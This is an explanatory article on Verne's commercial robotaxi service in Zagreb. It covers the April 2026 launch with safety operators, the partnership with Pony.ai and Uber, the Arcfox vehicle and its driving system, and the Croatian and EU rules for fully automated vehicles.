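# Verne's commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb

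## What was launched in Zagreb, and by whom

On 8 April 2026 the Croatian company Verne began selling rides in self-driving cars in Zagreb and called this Europe's first commercial robotaxi service. A trained operator sat in the driver's seat of every car, and eight months later one still does on every ride the public can buy. Verne has been testing cars with an empty driver's seat since September, but the city has to change its traffic rules before Verne can sell such rides, according to tportal's *Zagreb mijenja pravila za Rimčeve robotaksije* (2026). That change was still a draft in early December.

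### What a robotaxi is

A robotaxi is a self-driving car that passengers book for a single trip, like a taxi. *Verne robotaxi service launches for PUBLIC in Zagreb with 9 robotaxis* (Juurikas, 2026) describes a trip shown in a film that Verne made. The customer orders a car in an app and unlocks it with their phone when it arrives. During the ride, a screen in the back shows the vehicles the car has detected nearby and has a button for calling support.

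An automated driving system drives Verne's cars. Its hardware and software do all the driving within a defined area and under defined conditions, repeating a cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, measure the surroundings. The software uses these measurements to work out where the car is and what is near it, estimate where other road users will go next, and choose a path and speed. It then sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor.

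AFP's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026) describes a ride in May during which an oncoming vehicle strayed into the wrong lane. The robotaxi stopped abruptly, and a voice in the cabin apologised to the passengers for braking. The person in the driver's seat never had to step in.

The system does all the driving, but only within a defined area. Pony.ai, the Chinese company whose system drives the cars, put the original service area at about 90 square kilometres, including the airport, in its launch announcement, *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026). Passengers can choose where a ride starts and ends within that area. A system that handles the city centre well may not be able to handle a suburb across the river. Marko Pejković, Verne's chief executive, told AFP that the company adds a new zone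 only after detailed validation there.

SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industries, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the Zagreb service involves Level 4. A Level 4 system does all the driving inside its limits. If a failure prevents it from continuing safely, it must bring the car to a safe stop without relying on a person to take the wheel. The assistance systems in many private cars, by contrast, can steer and brake for long stretches but need a driver who is ready to take over.

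The level describes what the makers designed a system to do, not how well it does it, so a car is still Level 4 when a person sits at the wheel to check on it. In Zagreb this person is the safety operator, who watches the system and can take over the driving. Verne's film shows what the job can look like on a quiet day. At one point the car slowed to 40 kilometres an hour where it should have slowed only to 70, and the operator said he had reported it. Juurikas recounts that Pejković, who was in the back, conceded that such faults take a very long time to fix.

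### Paid, public, driverless

"Commercial robotaxi service" is a phrase that invites a reader to picture more than it promises. Three conditions are worth keeping apart:

- **Paid:** the passenger pays a fare.
- **Public:** any member of the public can book.
- **Driverless:** nobody sits at the wheel.

A service can meet any one of these without the others, as two examples from Verne show. On 30 March, nine days before the launch, Pejković ordered a car, rode in it and got a receipt. The ride was paid, but it had an operator on board and was hardly public, since Pejković ran the company. In the tests that began on 10 September, the driver's seat is empty but the passengers come by invitation, according to Avto-magazin's *Zagreb naredil velik korak proti robotaksijem* (2026).

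The April launch met the paid condition. Passengers paid a flat €1.99 per ride, which Claims Journal (2026) called a fraction of the price of a regular taxi. Pejković told AFP that the low price was meant to attract users and get their feedback, and that Verne expected it to rise. The fare is therefore almost no evidence of whether the business can support itself, but "commercial" in Verne's claim need only mean that passengers paid.

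It is less clear whether the launch was public. Pony.ai announced that "members of the public" could book and pay from that day, and Verne used nearly the same words. Juurikas reported the same day that the service was open to users Verne had accepted from a waiting list, and that only they could download the app. A month later, about 300 people had access and another 4,000 were waiting, Pejković told Claims Journal, so roughly one in fourteen of the combined total could book.

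In April, Verne's service had customers from outside the company, a real step beyond carrying employees, but Verne chose who they were. A visitor arriving in Zagreb could not order a ride until 19 August, when bookings opened through Uber's app.

The launch did not meet the driverless condition. The cars drove themselves, but with trained operators on board to intervene if they drove badly. Some of the press coverage is misleading on this point. bne IntelliNews' *Verne launches Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026) describes the public booking "driverless rides" in its first sentence, then mentions the operators a little further down, which contradicts the ordinary sense of "driverless".

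Claims Journal reports that the operator was there because of local regulations, while AFP says it was in case someone needed to intervene. In its launch statement, carried in Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026), Verne said that removing the operator depended on regulatory approval and on the service reaching the required standards of safety and reliability.

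The operator seems to have been more than a legal formality in the first weeks, so a change in the law alone might not remove the need for one. Filip Cindrić, Verne's head of country operations, told AFP in May that most rides ended "without any intervention", which implies that some did require it. He did not say how many, and an intervention can be anything from a cautious tap on the brake to the prevention of a crash.

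Verne was then aiming for fully driverless operation by the end of 2026, if regulators approved. By mid-October, the expected public launch of these rides had moved to 2027, according to tportal's *Verne* (2026).

### From Project 3 Mobility to Verne

Verne began as a project of the Rimac Group, the Zagreb-based business that the Croatian entrepreneur Mate Rimac built on electric supercars. Sources disagree about when it began. Autoblog's *Rimac is developing a robotaxi ecosystem it wants to launch in 2026* (2024) dates the first work to about 2018. AFP says the company was founded in 2019, which is consistent with Juurikas's statement that it was six and a half years old at the launch. Balkan Green Energy News' *Project 3 Mobility secures EUR 100 million for autonomous electric robotaxi* (2024) gives 2021.

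These dates probably mark different events. The project became public in the summer of 2021, when a Croatian news outlet came across a filing with the transport ministry. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that some of a €500 million funding round for the Rimac Group would go into robotaxis, and that prototypes had been running for two years. Mate Rimac explained the silence that summer by saying that the industry had "so many PowerPoint companies" that announced big things and failed to deliver them, and that he preferred to promise less.

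The company was then called Project 3 Mobility, or P3. Autoblog describes it as a separate arm within Rimac, but by February 2024 it had raised about €100 million from private investors, including the South Korean carmaker Kia and a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Wood (2024) lists the Rimac Group as one investor in P3. Descriptions of its relationship to Rimac have varied since. The Next Web's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service is live in Zagreb* (2026) describes Verne as "spun out of" Rimac, while tportal still counted it as part of the Rimac Group in October 2026.

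On 26 June 2024 the company presented itself to the public at the Rimac Campus as Verne, a new name taken from the novelist Jules Verne. Mobileye (2024), an Israeli maker of driving systems and Verne's chosen supplier at the time, names Mate Rimac, Pejković and Adriano Mudri as the founders. Pejković became chief executive, and Mudri, who had designed Rimac's Nevera supercar, became chief design officer. All three founders came from the Rimac Group.

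They showed a two-seat electric car that they had designed for driverless rides from the start. SAFU, the Croatian agency that handles contracts for EU-funded projects, said on its page *Rimac Introduces Robotaxi* that the car was due to begin operating in Zagreb in 2026. Autoblog had reported the same target, with Croatia as the first market, in the January before the presentation.

On 8 April, Pejković said, "We said we would launch in Zagreb in 2026. Today, we did." The launch matched the city and year in the 2024 plan, but Verne had not yet delivered the rest of it. The service used Arcfox Alpha T5s from the Chinese manufacturer BAIC, with a driving system from Pony.ai instead of Mobileye. The cars had steering wheels, and a person sat behind the wheel in each one. The Next Web described the arrangement as a bridge until Verne's own two-seater is ready for production.

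### Who does what

Years before the change of supplier, Mate Rimac had argued that the driving system was not the core of the product. He thought too many people concentrated on it and missed "the bigger picture", and he suspected that other parts of the business would set one robotaxi company apart from another. Autoblog mentions chargers, storage hubs and parking spaces among the things Project 3 Mobility was working on. According to SAFU, the software that the company planned to write itself consisted of an app for ordering rides and a platform for managing the service, so the 2024 plan already relied on another company's driving system.

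The present division of work dates from 26 March 2026, when Verne, Pony.ai and Uber announced a partnership. Pony.ai provides the automated driving system. Founded in 2016 and listed in New York and Hong Kong, it is far larger than Verne. It was aiming for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, of which Zagreb contributed about ten. Pony.ai expands this way through what it calls "joint deployment", in which it provides the robotaxi technology and its experience of running such services, while a local partner runs operations, prepares the market and deals with regulators.

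In Zagreb that partner is Verne, which owns the fleet and runs the service day to day. The safety operator on AFP's ride was a Verne employee. Verne also leads the work of getting regulatory approval in Europe. It spent years in close discussion with Zagreb's regulators and local authorities, and The Next Web judges that its ties to Rimac, one of Croatia's best-known technology companies, made this easier. Verne has its own booking app and coordinates the cars across that app and Uber's.

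The split leaves Verne exposed because it answers to the city and its passengers for how the cars behave in traffic, while Pony.ai supplies the system that drives them. If a car mishandles a junction, Verne can take it off the road or keep it away from that junction, but a lasting fix to the driving software has to involve Pony.ai. Pony.ai also depends on Verne, though less heavily. It needs someone in Europe to obtain the permits and run the cars, but Zagreb is a small part of its business and, for now, the whole of Verne's robotaxi service.

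Uber offers the robotaxis in an app that people already use to order rides, so Verne does not have to win every passenger itself. Uber is also supposed to invest in Verne, but some later reports overstate what was announced. The announcement, as carried by the Australian news agency AAP, said that Uber "intends to invest in Verne" as a strategic partner. Two weeks later The Next Web reported that Uber was already investing, and by May AFP was describing Verne as "backed by Uber". Juurikas noted on launch day that the companies had disclosed only an intention to invest, without details, and guessed that the investment would depend on milestones such as the launch itself.

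## Choosing the car and the driving system

Verne chose to buy a driving system rather than develop one, and used two suppliers in turn. It also chose to start carrying passengers in an existing car instead of waiting for its own two-seater.

### Why Verne buys its driving system

A company that develops its own driving system controls how its cars drive and can fix faults itself, but it needs years of testing and a great deal of money before it earns its first fare. Pony.ai lost about $261 million from operations in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, while Verne says it has attracted more than €150 million in private investment in total. Not all of Pony.ai's loss came from software development, but Verne could hardly have matched spending on that scale.

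The Croatian business magazine Lider (2025) reported that by February 2025 Verne had bought a complete system from Mobileye, the supplier in its 2024 plan, and that the two companies were testing it in Zagreb.

The later switch to Pony.ai did not change the policy. The Next Web wrote in April 2026 that Verne's own platform was still in development, but Cindrić, Verne's operations director, said in October that Pony.ai's system was not a stopgap for one of Verne's own. Mrazović reports in *Volan ostaje, vozača nema* (2026) that Cindrić expects all driving systems to be more or less the same in the foreseeable future, so Verne will concentrate on what passengers can do during a ride, such as watching films.

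The two systems are at different stages of deployment. By the end of March 2026, Pony.ai was running more than 1,400 robotaxis and had permits for driverless service in China's four biggest cities, according to its *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026), which contains its US annual report. Mobileye has described the first generation of its system as running pilots in Norway, Germany and the United States with limited services and features. In June, Mobileye (2026) announced its own robotaxi business, to start in a US city in 2027.

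A company that wanted to sell rides in Zagreb in spring 2026 was therefore choosing between products at quite different stages of readiness. In Verne's film of the first paid ride, Pejković praised Pony.ai's system and called the company a good partner, but the difference in readiness probably had more to do with the switch.

Suppliers' designs also differ. Juurikas notes that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at low speed, while those of Waymo, the American robotaxi company, can only tell the car which action to take. Verne's arrangement with Pony.ai follows Waymo's approach. Zhang Ning of Pony.ai says that Waymo still uses some industrial-grade components, while Pony.ai uses parts that meet carmakers' standards, as ChinaEVHome reports in *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (2025). Zhang was talking about a competitor, so the remark is better evidence that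 the designs differ than that Pony.ai's is better.

Cindrić was talking about the future, so none of this refutes him. The decision to buy depends only on several good systems being for sale, not on their becoming identical. If he is right, Verne will be able to change supplier without losing much, but its rivals will be able to buy equally good systems and easily copy its screen for films. If he is wrong, the quality of the service will depend heavily on which system Verne has picked, and replacing it would mean fitting different sensors and computers and then testing the cars in Zagreb again.

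### The Arcfox Alpha T5

Pony.ai and BAIC jointly developed the robotaxi version of the Arcfox Alpha T5, an electric SUV, on BAIC's platform for electric cars, according to SMM's *Pony.ai begins public road testing of 7th-gen autonomous vehicles in Beijing* (2025). The platform allows for the duplicate systems that driverless operation requires. Verne therefore did not have to adapt an ordinary car's brakes for computer control.

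Pony.ai showed the BAIC model in Shanghai in April 2025, alongside Toyota and GAC models with the same seventh-generation driving system. By October it had built 300 of the BAIC cars. Verne could therefore order a car already in production while its own was still in development.

The system has 34 sensors, if one counts the collision sensors as a single set, as Pony.ai does:

| Sensor | Number | What it contributes |
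|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 9 | Distance and three-dimensional shape, by day or night |
| Camera | 14 | Colour and detail, such as traffic lights and signs |
| Radar | 4 | Distance and speed, including in rain, snow and fog |
| Microphone | 4 | Sounds outside the car, such as sirens |
| Wade sensor | 2 | Water on the road |
| Collision sensor set | 1 | Contact with another object |

The different types of sensor overlap by design because each has its own weaknesses. Low sun can blind a camera but hardly affects radar, while radar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. Pony.ai says the sensors together can detect objects up to 650 metres away.

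Speed determines how much of that range the car needs. The car can reach 130 km/h, but Mrazović reported a cap of 80 km/h in October 2026. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At a firm deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 62 metres to stop from 80 km/h and about 163 metres from 130 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take effect. Both figures are far below 650 metres. In a city, though, the difficulty is usually someone stepping out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead, because the car's sensors can't detect a person through the van.

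Four Nvidia Orin X chips process the measurements. ChinaEVHome reports that together they can perform 1,016 trillion operations a second. Pony.ai began mass-producing the controller that holds them in 2025, and has since announced a successor in *Pony.ai Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform*.

On a driverless ride, there is no safety operator to take over if the computer fails, so the car has to handle the failure itself. The *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* describes duplicate sensors, computers, power supplies and actuators (the devices that steer and brake the car). Processors check one another's output, and a second power supply keeps the computers running if the main one fails.

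Pony.ai says its driving system has three modes. In normal operation, everything works. After a fault, the car switches to a degraded mode, which uses physically separate sensors and computers to drive on to a safe place. If the fault is too serious for that, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means at least stopping in its lane without hitting anything. Data on how often Zagreb's cars have needed the degraded mode or the minimal risk manoeuvre would be a better test of the design than the company's description.

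Pony.ai mostly publishes its cost reductions as percentages. According to The Robot Report, the parts of the seventh-generation driving kit cost 70 per cent less than those of its predecessor, with computing down 80 per cent and solid-state lidar down 68 per cent. These percentages do not show what Verne pays for a car in Zagreb, where shipping, European approval and a small order all add to the cost.

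The cost per kilometre also depends on how long the kit lasts. EVMagz gives its design life as 600,000 kilometres. By September the Zagreb fleet of about ten cars had driven a little over 200,000 kilometres in total. That is roughly a thirtieth of the design life per car, so there is no evidence from Zagreb so far on the kit's durability.

### Mapping Zagreb

Pony.ai had trained its driving system mainly in China, and Zagreb has different streets and traffic rules from Guangzhou or Shenzhen. Wood mentions narrow, winding streets and a mix of medieval and modern neighbourhoods. Pejković said the companies had to rework parts of the system for Europe. For example, the cars may not turn right at a red light in Zagreb, although they may in China.

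Much of the local knowledge is in a high-definition map. Cindrić told Mrazović that mapping and data collection had calibrated the system for Zagreb's traffic, and that it contains "absolutely every sign, pedestrian crossing, cycle lane, tram track". He did not describe the procedure, but makers of such maps usually send cars with lidar, cameras and precise positioning down every street, often several times. Software then combines the recordings into one three-dimensional model, removes anything that moved, and marks the fixed features. People check the result and add the traffic rules, including which lanes allow left turns, where cars must wait, who gives way and the speed limits.

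With a map of this kind, the system does not have to work everything out as it drives. It can look for a traffic light where the map shows one, or anticipate a crossing behind a bend. The map cannot show the colour of the light or a delivery van that stopped in the cycle lane a minute ago, and roadworks can make it wrong overnight. The cars therefore plan their routes with current information on weather, road conditions and closures.

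The fault on the first paid ride, when the car slowed to 40 km/h instead of 70, could have come from a wrong speed limit in the map or a mistake in how the software interpreted the road. Juurikas does not report which it was. The cause matters because correcting one map entry is a much smaller job than changing how the software behaves everywhere.

Pony.ai says its tools typically let the system adapt to a new city in less than two weeks, and that its newer software depends less on maps. The *Annual Report 2025* presents Zagreb as proof that the technology carries over to new places, because it handled the complex traffic of the centre "from day one". Verne gives a more modest account, in which its team saw a big difference after four or five months of testing but still had "lots to improve". Both accounts can be true if "adapting" means driving usefully with an operator at the wheel. Driving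 well enough to do without an operator takes longer, and in the spring of 2026 Zagreb was evidence only that the system could drive usefully with one.

### A left turn across the tram tracks

A left turn uses most of the system's functions. Suppose a robotaxi has to turn left across tram tracks in the middle of the street and enter a side street that begins with a pedestrian crossing. The light is green in both directions, and there is no separate turn arrow. An oncoming car is 60 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h. A tram is approaching from behind, 40 metres away at 30 km/h, and a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb. The situation and numbers are invented, but the steps follow Pony.ai's description in the *Overseas Regulatory Announcement*.

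The system starts by locating the car. Between tall buildings, satellite positioning can be off by several metres, enough to place the car on the tram tracks when it is in its lane. Pony.ai combines satellite positioning with the map and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Such systems commonly match the kerbs, walls and poles that lidar detects to the same objects in the map, and can locate the car to within about ten centimetres.

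The next step is perception. Cameras detect the green light, lidar outlines the tram and the pedestrian, and radar measures how fast the oncoming car is approaching. The software combines these measurements, classifies the objects and tracks each one over time. Pony.ai supplements its neural networks with fixed rules, for example that pedestrians do not usually move faster than 10 metres per second. If a pedestrian seems to jump three metres in a tenth of a second, the software has probably confused two people.

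The system then predicts several possible paths for each road user and gives each path a probability. The oncoming car will most likely go straight on and reach the junction in about 4.3 seconds. The tram will get there in 4.8 seconds unless it slows down, and it cannot swerve. The pedestrian might have a 70 per cent chance of waiting at the kerb and a 30 per cent chance of stepping onto the crossing.

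Planning turns these predictions into a decision. If the robotaxi needs six seconds to clear the tracks and the oncoming lane, it has to wait before the tracks, out of the tram's way. The decision is harder once the tram and the oncoming car have passed but the pedestrian is still at the kerb. If the robotaxi sets off and the pedestrian then steps out, it will have to stop short of the crossing, perhaps with its rear still on the tracks. So before it reaches the tracks, it has to decide whether it can get through the crossing.

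Pony.ai says its planner looks for the best decision under each prediction while staying prepared for the worst case. On that principle, a 30 per cent chance that the pedestrian will cross should be enough to keep the car waiting, unless there is room to stop on the far side, clear of the tracks.

A robotaxi that waits for certainty before moving could also sit through the whole green phase with a queue behind it. Other people react to what the robotaxi does. An oncoming driver may slow down when the robotaxi edges forward, or accelerate to get past first. Pony.ai compares these combinations of actions using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

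When the way is clear, the control software converts the chosen path into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. It measures how the car moves and corrects any deviation from the path. The system can still change the plan if a runner appears at the last moment. At 15 km/h, with the same firm braking as before, the car can stop in a little over two metres, plus the distance it travels while the system reacts.

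If a minimal risk manoeuvre stops the car in its lane halfway through this turn, the car avoids a collision but blocks a tram line. After a less serious fault, the car would be in the degraded mode, in which it could finish the turn and pull over.

Pony.ai's current software separates these steps less strictly than the example suggests. The company now trains much of the chain together so that less information is lost between steps. Much of the training takes place in PonyWorld, a simulator where the system tries out manoeuvres and receives rewards for safe, comfortable and efficient driving. Pony.ai estimates that PonyWorld can generate more than ten billion miles of simulated driving a week. For Zagreb, realistic behaviour by the simulated trams and drivers matters more than the number of miles.

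### The two-seater

Verne's own car has no steering wheel, pedals or conventional dashboard. Automotive Interiors World describes a 43-inch display, a touchpad, a sunroof called the Halo ring, and extra-large seats for working or resting. Energy Market Price (2024) reports that Verne chose two seats after seeing research that nine out of ten taxi rides carry only one or two people. Leaving out the other seats makes room in a compact car, and the company promised more legroom than in a Rolls-Royce. Groups of three or more would need a different car or two of these.

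Verne originally planned to use the same Mobileye platform that Volkswagen had chosen for its self-driving ID Buzz van. When Verne announced its partnership with Pony.ai in March 2026, EVwire guessed that the company would drop Mobileye for the two-seater as well, but noted that there was no official confirmation. The choice affects the car's design because another supplier's system may need different sensor positions, power supply and cooling.

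Predictions of when the car will arrive have become vaguer. In April The Next Web expected a factory near Zagreb to begin production in 2026, while the launch announcement, as published in eMove360's *Verne Robotaxi in Zagreb*, said only that Verne would "eventually" deploy the car. In October Cindrić said work on the car was continuing and the aim was to have it on the road at some point. By then Verne had drawn money from Croatia's EU-funded recovery plan to develop it.

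Cindrić said the two-seater is not in service partly because there are no suitable rules for it. A new model needs type approval, which is official confirmation that it meets the technical rules, and many of those rules assume that somebody is driving. Even EU-wide approval for fully driverless cars would cover no more than 1,500 a year, according to Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*.

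Even with approval, Verne's own car would not have suited a service that still needs a safety operator. The operator needs a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and would take up one of the two seats. Engineers can fit temporary controls to a prototype, but the design is practical only once nobody has to supervise the driving. The Arcfox lets Verne carry passengers in the meantime, though its driver's seat will be wasted space once the operator leaves.

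Pejković said during the first paid ride that a safe ride comes first and that the two-seater, with its better interior, is an upgrade for later. The Arcfox already has some of that upgrade. For the driverless tests that began in September, Verne replaced the front passenger seat with a large display, a touchscreen console and more storage, as Alvarez describes in *First driverless robotaxi in Europe* (2026). The Arcfox has to keep its steering wheel and pedals.

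## Getting permission from the EU, Croatia and the city

The Arcfox still has a steering wheel, and what Verne may do with the car in Zagreb depends largely on whether someone is in the driver's seat. Verne can probably carry passengers under Croatia's taxi rules if a qualified driver sits there. To run the service with the seat empty, it needs a car that the authorities accept as fully automated, a city rule on where such cars may go, the city's approval, a test of the whole service and a licence from the transport ministry.

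### Approving and registering the car

A driverless car needs type approval for its driving system as well as for the car itself. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the EU-wide procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving system. It applies to fully automated vehicles, which are designed and built to move without driver supervision. The manufacturer applies for the approval. For the Arcfox, that is presumably BAIC, with Pony.ai providing the evidence about its driving system, while for the two-seater it would be Verne.

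The limit of 1,500 cars a year that Popa reported comes from the EU's small-series rules, which cap how many vehicles of one type a manufacturer can put on the market each year. The cap hardly affects a fleet of about ten cars, but it would matter to a factory near Zagreb that hoped to supply two-seaters to many cities.

Type approval lets an owner register a car but doesn't give anyone the right to sell rides in it. The Croatian government's final bill to amend the traffic safety law, *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o sigurnosti prometa na* (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, 2024), restates the country's registration rules. To register a car, an owner can present a certificate of conformity, which shows that the car matches an approved type, or a national certificate for that single vehicle. If somebody converts a car or replaces a standard part with a non-standard one, the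 changed parts have to pass tests before the car goes on the road.

The Zagreb fleet could have used either certificate. Approving cars one at a time is practical for a fleet of ten but tedious for a thousand. The registration papers would show which certificate the Arcfoxes have. More importantly, they should also show whether Croatia has accepted the cars as fully automated vehicles or as ordinary electric cars with extra equipment. An ordinary car can carry passengers with a driver aboard, but it would need further approval to carry them without one.

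After registration, the cars are subject to roadside inspections. Ministarstvo unutarnjih poslova's *Pravilnik o dopunama Pravilnika o tehničkim pregledima vozila na cesti* (2025) adds checks for fully automated vehicles to the interior ministry's rules on these inspections. Inspectors check whether the sensors are in place and working, whether passengers can communicate with the outside, which version of the driving software the car runs and which faults it has recorded. They may do the detailed inspection only at an inspection station, where an operator follows their instructions to move the car under manual control. If nobody can control the car manually, the inspection cannot go ahead.

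The Arcfox easily meets that last requirement. Verne's two-seater would need a substitute for a steering wheel and pedals, such as a hand-held controller that staff plug in when needed.

### The two laws of 2024

Until late 2024, Croatian law required a driver to sit in the driver's seat except in a fully automated vehicle, but it set no conditions for testing such a vehicle or using it in traffic. The government filled the gap by amending the transport law, which covers the business of carrying passengers, and the traffic safety law, which covers the vehicle's behaviour on the road and the people who oversee it.

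On 3 October 2024, the government sent parliament the transport bill, Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o prijevozu u cestovnom* (2024). The amended law applied from 5 December, according to a consolidated version, *Zakon o prijevozu u cestovnom prometu* (2018), from Croatia's official gazette, Narodne novine. The government sent parliament the traffic safety bill on 14 November, and by early January the interior ministry was citing the enacted amendments in its regulations.

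Parliament can change a final bill before passing it, so the authoritative wording is the one published in the gazette. In June 2026 the government proposed further changes to the transport law in Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o prijevozu u cestovnom prometu* (2026), which also reprints the text in force. The central definition there differs from the one in the 2024 bill only by a few grammatical changes.

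Under that definition, automated passenger transport is public transport that a company registered in Croatia provides with fully automated vehicles, within an area fixed in advance. One passenger or a group travelling together places a single order through an app and makes a single payment. The app must show the maximum price and planned route beforehand.

Under this definition, a robotaxi cannot pick up somebody who waves from the kerb, because passengers have to order through an app. The fare cannot rise above the promised maximum, even if the car gets stuck in traffic. Pony.ai could not run the service from China without a Croatian company such as Verne.

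### The transport ministry's licence

A company needs a licence from the transport ministry to provide automated passenger transport, and the 2024 transport bill sets ten conditions for getting one. Five would be familiar to any haulier or bus company: the applicant must have a good reputation, sufficient funds, professional competence, a base in Croatia and no unpaid taxes or social insurance contributions.

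The other five concern the vehicles and the service:

- The company owns at least one registered vehicle for this kind of transport.
- It has enough operators for the number of vehicles on the road.
- The local authority has given its approval.
- A certificate shows that the vehicles meet the rules on conformity.
- The ministry has tested the service and reported that it meets the requirements.

The company must also have a qualified transport manager and a remote intervention operator. If the ministry refuses the licence, the company cannot file an administrative appeal but can go to court.

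The cars may pick up and drop off passengers only within the area set by the licence. In return, they may stop for passengers at public transport stops and taxi ranks, and drive in lanes reserved for public transport. Having a legal place to stop is very useful in the centre of Zagreb, where a robotaxi waiting in a traffic lane can hold up a tram.

Narodne novine's *Pravilnik o posebnim uvjetima za vozila kojima se obavlja javni cestovni prijevoz* (2018), an ordinance on vehicles for public transport, describes the ministry's test in detail. In the version in force in February 2025, the minister appoints a commission with two members from the transport ministry, one from the interior ministry and one from the body that manages the roads. The commission tests the service in real conditions with one registered sample car, and a representative of the manufacturer must attend. If the sample fails,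 the company may not use any car of that series. The manufacturer or owner pays for the whole procedure.

The commission checks whether passengers can order and pay for rides through the app, and whether the cars choose sensible places to stop. It examines remote intervention, including the data link, the operators' training and the room they work in. It also looks at how the company handles incidents, maintains the cars, protects them from hackers and works with the city and the emergency services. A member who disagrees with the result can add a separate opinion to the report.

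This list sets no minimum distance that the cars must have driven and no maximum crash rate, so a commission could approve a well-run service without measuring how often its cars make dangerous mistakes. Evidence of those mistakes has to come from the approval of the driving system and from Verne's own records.

In 2024 the transport ministry was also preparing technical rules that affect how the car drives. *Pravilnik o izmjenama i dopunama Pravilnika o tehničkim uvjetima vozila u prometu*, a draft on the government's consultation site e-Savjetovanja, would require a fully automated vehicle to protect its passengers and other road users equally. In an unexpected situation, the vehicle should try to avoid an accident by doing what a driver would normally do, such as braking hard. It would also have to recognise officials, presumably including police officers directing traffic, and follow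 their instructions. The company would have to prove that the vehicle can do this when applying for its licence.

The draft also requires the vehicle to bring itself to a safe standstill if its data link to the remote intervention operator fails for more than 60 seconds. In that time, a car travelling at 50 km/h could cover more than 800 metres with nobody able to reach it. The rule makes sense only if the car can drive safely without outside help, as a Level 4 system is supposed to do. The time limit ensures that passengers do not travel far without anyone to talk to if something goes wrong.

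### Operators who do not drive

Croatian law has an "operator in the vehicle", who is easy to confuse with Verne's safety operator but does not drive. According to the traffic safety bill, an operator in the vehicle is somebody aboard a fully automated vehicle who can do the following:

- switch the driving system on or off, or restart it
- order it to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre
- confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car is standing still
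- after a minimal risk manoeuvre, order the system to move the car to a suitable place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h
- choose or change the route and the stops
- help passengers in clearly defined emergencies.

The driving system still does all the driving in each of these cases. A remote intervention operator can perform the same tasks from outside the car if it is safe, and does not drive either.

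The bill defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as one that minimises danger to traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. The car should end up in a stable standstill with a reduced risk of collision. "Reduced" is open to interpretation, since a car that has stopped in its lane is unlikely to hit anything but may still be hit.

When the robotaxi in the earlier example breaks off its left turn and stops on the tram tracks, an operator in the vehicle can order the driving system to move it off. At 6 km/h, the car needs nine seconds to cover 15 metres, and the tram can then pass. If the system is too badly damaged to move the car, no command on the list will help, and somebody has to drive it by hand or tow it away. Verne's safety operator would take the wheel.

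The difference matters even more in the second before a crash. If the driving system overlooks a cyclist, a safety operator who is paying attention can brake or steer at once. An operator in the vehicle can order a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the same system that missed the cyclist then has to carry it out. A remote intervention operator first has to notice the danger on a screen. Neither can protect against sudden mistakes as well as a safety operator can, so the driving system has to be good enough to drive without one.

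The law requires both operators to have a special initial qualification and a valid driving licence, although they do not drive. They must be in Croatia while they work, so they cannot work from a control room in Guangzhou. An operator who breaks these rules risks a fine of €1,000 to €5,000.

The public transport ordinance requires at least one remote intervention operator for every ten vehicles on the road, so one on duty would be enough for Verne's present fleet. While the company is testing the service, it can instead have one operator in each vehicle. If the cars ran day and night, covering the remote post would take 168 hours a week, or slightly more than four full-time jobs at 40 hours each. Keeping safety operators in ten cars for the same hours would take more than forty full-time jobs.

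### Rules for driverless cars in traffic

The traffic safety bill allows a fully automated vehicle to drive within an approved area, which local authorities determine. Outside that area, the vehicle also needs approval from the transport ministry. The ministry can give approval only if the owner is a company and the vehicle is registered in Croatia for public transport.

The bill's explanatory notes describe the approval differently for testing. According to them, a company may test only on roads within an area that the road manager has approved. This would explain how tests with an empty driver's seat could begin in September, before the city had written any rule for such cars, though the notes are less binding than the bill's articles.

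To make the vehicles recognisable to other people, the ordinance requires the words POTPUNO AUTOMATIZIRANO VOZILO, "fully automated vehicle", on the front, back and sides, in letters at least nine centimetres high. The front text is in mirror writing so that a driver ahead can read it in the rear-view mirror. The car also needs a display showing the certificate number of the remote intervention operator in charge of it.

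Recognisable robotaxis can attract pranks. Someone who knows that a car will always stop for pedestrians can trap it by standing in front of it. The bill therefore forbids people from deliberately obstructing a fully automated vehicle, or from forcing it into an unnecessary minimal risk manoeuvre. It does not forbid crossing the road in front of one in the normal way.

If a fully automated vehicle breaks a traffic rule, its owner, which in Zagreb is Verne, is responsible. Where the law sets a fine for an individual, a company pays that fine plus €230, so an offence that costs a human driver €60 would cost Verne €290. The owner is not responsible if somebody tampered with the vehicle without authority. If another person's culpable action caused the offence, that person is liable, and the owner has to identify them and explain what they did.

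If a faulty software update from Pony.ai made the cars run red lights, the authorities would turn to Verne first. Verne could try to show that a particular person at Pony.ai was to blame, but errors in software that hundreds of engineers have worked on can rarely be traced to one person. Verne would more likely pay and then try to recover the money under its contract. The article deals only with offences and does not settle who compensates someone the car injures.

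The bill requires the car's owner to store driving data for 30 days after an operator intervenes, the car enters a minimal risk condition, an accident or other dangerous incident occurs, or the car changes lane or turns unexpectedly. A video system must record continuously, but it saves the recording only when an incident triggers the car's event data recorder. The owner must keep the saved video for 90 days. If the data or video are evidence in legal proceedings, the owner must keep them until the proceedings end.

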